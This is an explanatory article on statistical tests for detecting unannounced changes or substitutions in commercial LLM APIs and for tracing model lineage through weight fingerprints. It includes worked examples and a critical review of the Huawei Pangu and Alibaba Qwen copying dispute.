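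The study's most useful control was asking the same version the same questions twice. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between the March and June versions, while repeated runs of a single version changed only 2.8% of answers (March) and 7.0% (June).

### A small two-sample test

OpenAI had labeled those versions. To detect an unannounced change, an auditor can collect answers at two times and calculate how often chance alone would make them differ so much. Suppose the auditor asks a model to pick a color, 50 times in each month:

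| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| June | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Expected each month if nothing changed | 25 | 15 | 10 |

The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared gaps, each divided by the expected count:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\text{observed} - \text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}} = 2\cdot\frac{5^2}{25} + 2\cdot\frac{0^2}{15} + 2\cdot\frac{5^2}{10} = 7$$

With three possible answers, an unchanged model would produce a value at least this high with probability $e^{-7/2}$, or about 3%, which is the p-value. The same proportions in 100 answers per month would give a statistic of 14 and a p-value of about 0.1%.

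A p-value of 3% is fairly good evidence that a model has changed if it comes from a single planned test, but weak evidence if it comes from a monitor that runs all the time. A daily test at the 5% level raises about 18 false alarms a year on a model that never changes.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, apply this test to relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models and could substitute cheaper ones. They ask five multiple-choice questions 50 times each and compare the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source. They then combine the five p-values:

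$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_j\right)\right], \qquad p = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan T$$

One very small p-value dominates the sum. If one question gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005.

For the four models that Miao and colleagues examined most closely, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct, and each audit cost less than five cents. There were 15 substitutions for every honest case, so a test that always reported a substitution would be correct 94% of the time. Still, accuracy above 99.5% implies a false-alarm rate below 8%.

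An alarm doesn't prove substitution, because the test often raised one when the researchers kept the same model but changed its system prompt or sampling settings. With GPT-6 Sol, the larger changes, such as giving the model a persona, triggered an alarm in every audit. A relay could also avoid detection by recognizing the audit questions and sending only those to the genuine model.

### Comparing longer answers

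Two long answers are rarely identical, so counting exact matches doesn't work for ordinary text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. With $k$ as this count, $P$ as the reference model and $Q$ as the API, they estimate

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_P')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y_Q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)]$$

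If two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average and two from different sources match at 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. The auditor can estimate the p-value by shuffling the answers between the two groups many times and counting how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected lower-precision weights and watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in the text) at a median rate of 77.4%, with a 5% false-alarm rate. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning on code more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even though the prompts came from Wikipedia.

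Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (each is one model at one provider) that served Meta's Llama models, and flagged 11. At their 1% false-alarm rate, they would expect less than one flag by chance. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity's answers were also less varied than the reference model's, which a sampling setting could cause, so the distance alone doesn't show that Perplexity had changed the weights.

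*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's GPT-5 differed from the official model on two benchmarks. It warns that passing the test doesn't guarantee that a reseller is serving the official model, because the test covers only the sampled answers. A newer test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) outperformed existing methods but needs a local copy of the genuine model.

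### Token probabilities and tied answers

Some APIs return log probabilities for the likeliest next tokens, which carry much more information than a single sampled token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x", request one token and record up to 20 log probabilities. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average ten requests from each period and calculate

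$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the average log probability of token $i$ in each period. Shuffling again gives the p-value.

This method had an AUC of 0.915 on 290 altered copies of five open models, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. Hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. The method could detect a single step of full fine-tuning. LoRA was harder to detect, probably because its first step changed the weights much less. In one model, the change was about 3,000 times smaller than with full fine-tuning.

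The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two would not give details. The method works only where an API returns log probabilities, and 23% of the endpoints they could reach on the OpenRouter service did so.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes using only the text the model returns. They search for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. At temperature zero, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change in the weights tends to break the tie.

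Suppose the two tokens appeared equally often in 50 reference answers, and the auditor now sends the same prompt $n$ more times. An unchanged model would give the same token every time with probability $2 \cdot (1/2)^n$, which is 25% for three requests and 0.2% for ten. The researchers make three requests per prompt but use five prompts. An unchanged model would repeat a single token within each of the five prompts about once in 1,000 tests.

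Daily monitoring of 53 endpoints for 23 days found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. The company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion.

| Method | What the API must return | Requests per test | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 250, up to 50 tokens each | Median detection rate of 77.4% at 5% false alarms |
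| Multiple-choice questions (Miao and colleagues) | Text | 250, short answers | Over 99.5% of decisions correct for four models |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | 10, one token each | AUC of 0.915 |
| Tied answers | Text at temperature zero | 15, one token each | AUC of 0.9 |

The accuracy figures are not directly comparable, because Miao and colleagues looked for whole-model substitutions, while the last two methods were also tested on tiny edits. One-token tests need so little output that they can run constantly, but they can miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a setting that shortens answers. They also can't show whether a change is harmful, so an alarm is a reason to run behavioral tests.

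### Fingerprints that survive further training

When two models' weights are public, an auditor can often tell whether one descends from the other by computing the cosine similarity between their weights. This was enough for the OLMo 2 checkpoint whose listed parent was wrong. According to *ImF* (2025), HuRef (Zeng et al., 2024) also uses the direction of the weights as a fingerprint, because that direction stays stable after pretraining.

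Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can rotate or reorder its weights without changing its answers, which ruins a direct comparison. Certain products of matrices survive. If $R$ is a rotation applied to both the query and key matrices, then

$$(RW_Q)^\top (RW_K) = W_Q^\top R^\top R\, W_K = W_Q^\top W_K$$

HuRef compares products of weight matrices in which such disguises cancel out. Merging is less of an obstacle because it usually combines fine-tuned versions of one base model, so the result stays close to that base. Extremely long further training could still weaken the fingerprint by moving the weights far from their original values.

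*REEF* (2024) compares representations instead, using centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA is unaffected by rotations and can compare vectors of different lengths, so REEF can still identify a model after its neurons are reordered. *ImF* describes REEF as robust to repeated fine-tuning, pruning and merging.

In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), HuRef and REEF each identified the correct base for all 48 modified models. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) gave REEF a harder test by including close relatives of the true parent among the candidates. REEF ranked the true parent first for 15 of 22 models and in the top three for 21. It seems better at finding the right family than the exact parent.

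### Tests with a known false-positive rate

A similarity score means little without knowing how often unrelated models score as high. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) solves this by comparing a model with altered copies that were equally likely to arise. For example, the order of the neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary at the start of training. If two models are unrelated, one should match the other no better in its real order than in a shuffled order. With $m$ shuffled copies,

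$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that match at least as well}}{m + 1}$$

If all 99 shuffled copies match worse than the real model, $p$ is 0.01. Unrelated models get a value this low at most 1% of the time, whatever data their developers used.

The tests found every related pair among 210 pairs of open models, and they still worked after fine-tuning on many tokens. Someone could defeat the version described here by reordering the neurons, which destroys the match. A second test first pairs up neurons by their activations, so it can handle disguised weights and changes of architecture. It can also show which components are related, which should help with models assembled from several parents. Only the first kind of test gives exact p-values.

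Even a tiny p-value doesn't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. For suspect models whose weights are private, *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact tests based on the suspect model's outputs, but they need the original model's training data.

### The Pangu dispute

On June 30, 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI accused the company of building it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, had calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's query, key, value and output matrices, then correlated the two models' layer-by-layer curves. The four correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927, while most pairs among the 12 models they compared scored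 between 0.3 and 0.7.

They argue that Huawei copied Qwen's layers into a mixture-of-experts model and trained it further. Their best support is a known case of this kind, Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba built from a smaller Qwen model. The two models had similar curves.

But the method reduces each matrix of millions of weights to a single number and ignores the level and scale of the resulting curve. Three layers with standard deviations of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 correlate perfectly with three at 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09, even if the models have no weights in common. Neighboring layers also tend to have similar values, so each layer adds less evidence than an independent observation would. Qwen models of different sizes correlated at up to about 0.9, so similar design and training might produce much of the resemblance. Yoon and colleagues tested only 12 models, which form 66 pairs, and give no false-positive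 rate.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab as saying that the model was not based on "incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The accusers had also found a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code, according to zhangxinyue (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that Huawei said it had referenced other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. That could explain the notice, which is evidence of shared code but not of shared weights. The accusers' analysis later disappeared from GitHub, according to The Decoder, but its removal doesn't show whether it was right.

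The correlation was a good reason to investigate, but it could not establish that Pangu descends from Qwen, because similar training choices could produce similar curves. Both models' weights are public, so an auditor could run a stronger test by pairing up their neurons by activation and checking whether they match better than those of unrelated models with similar designs. Similar training choices are much less likely to produce thousands of matching neurons.
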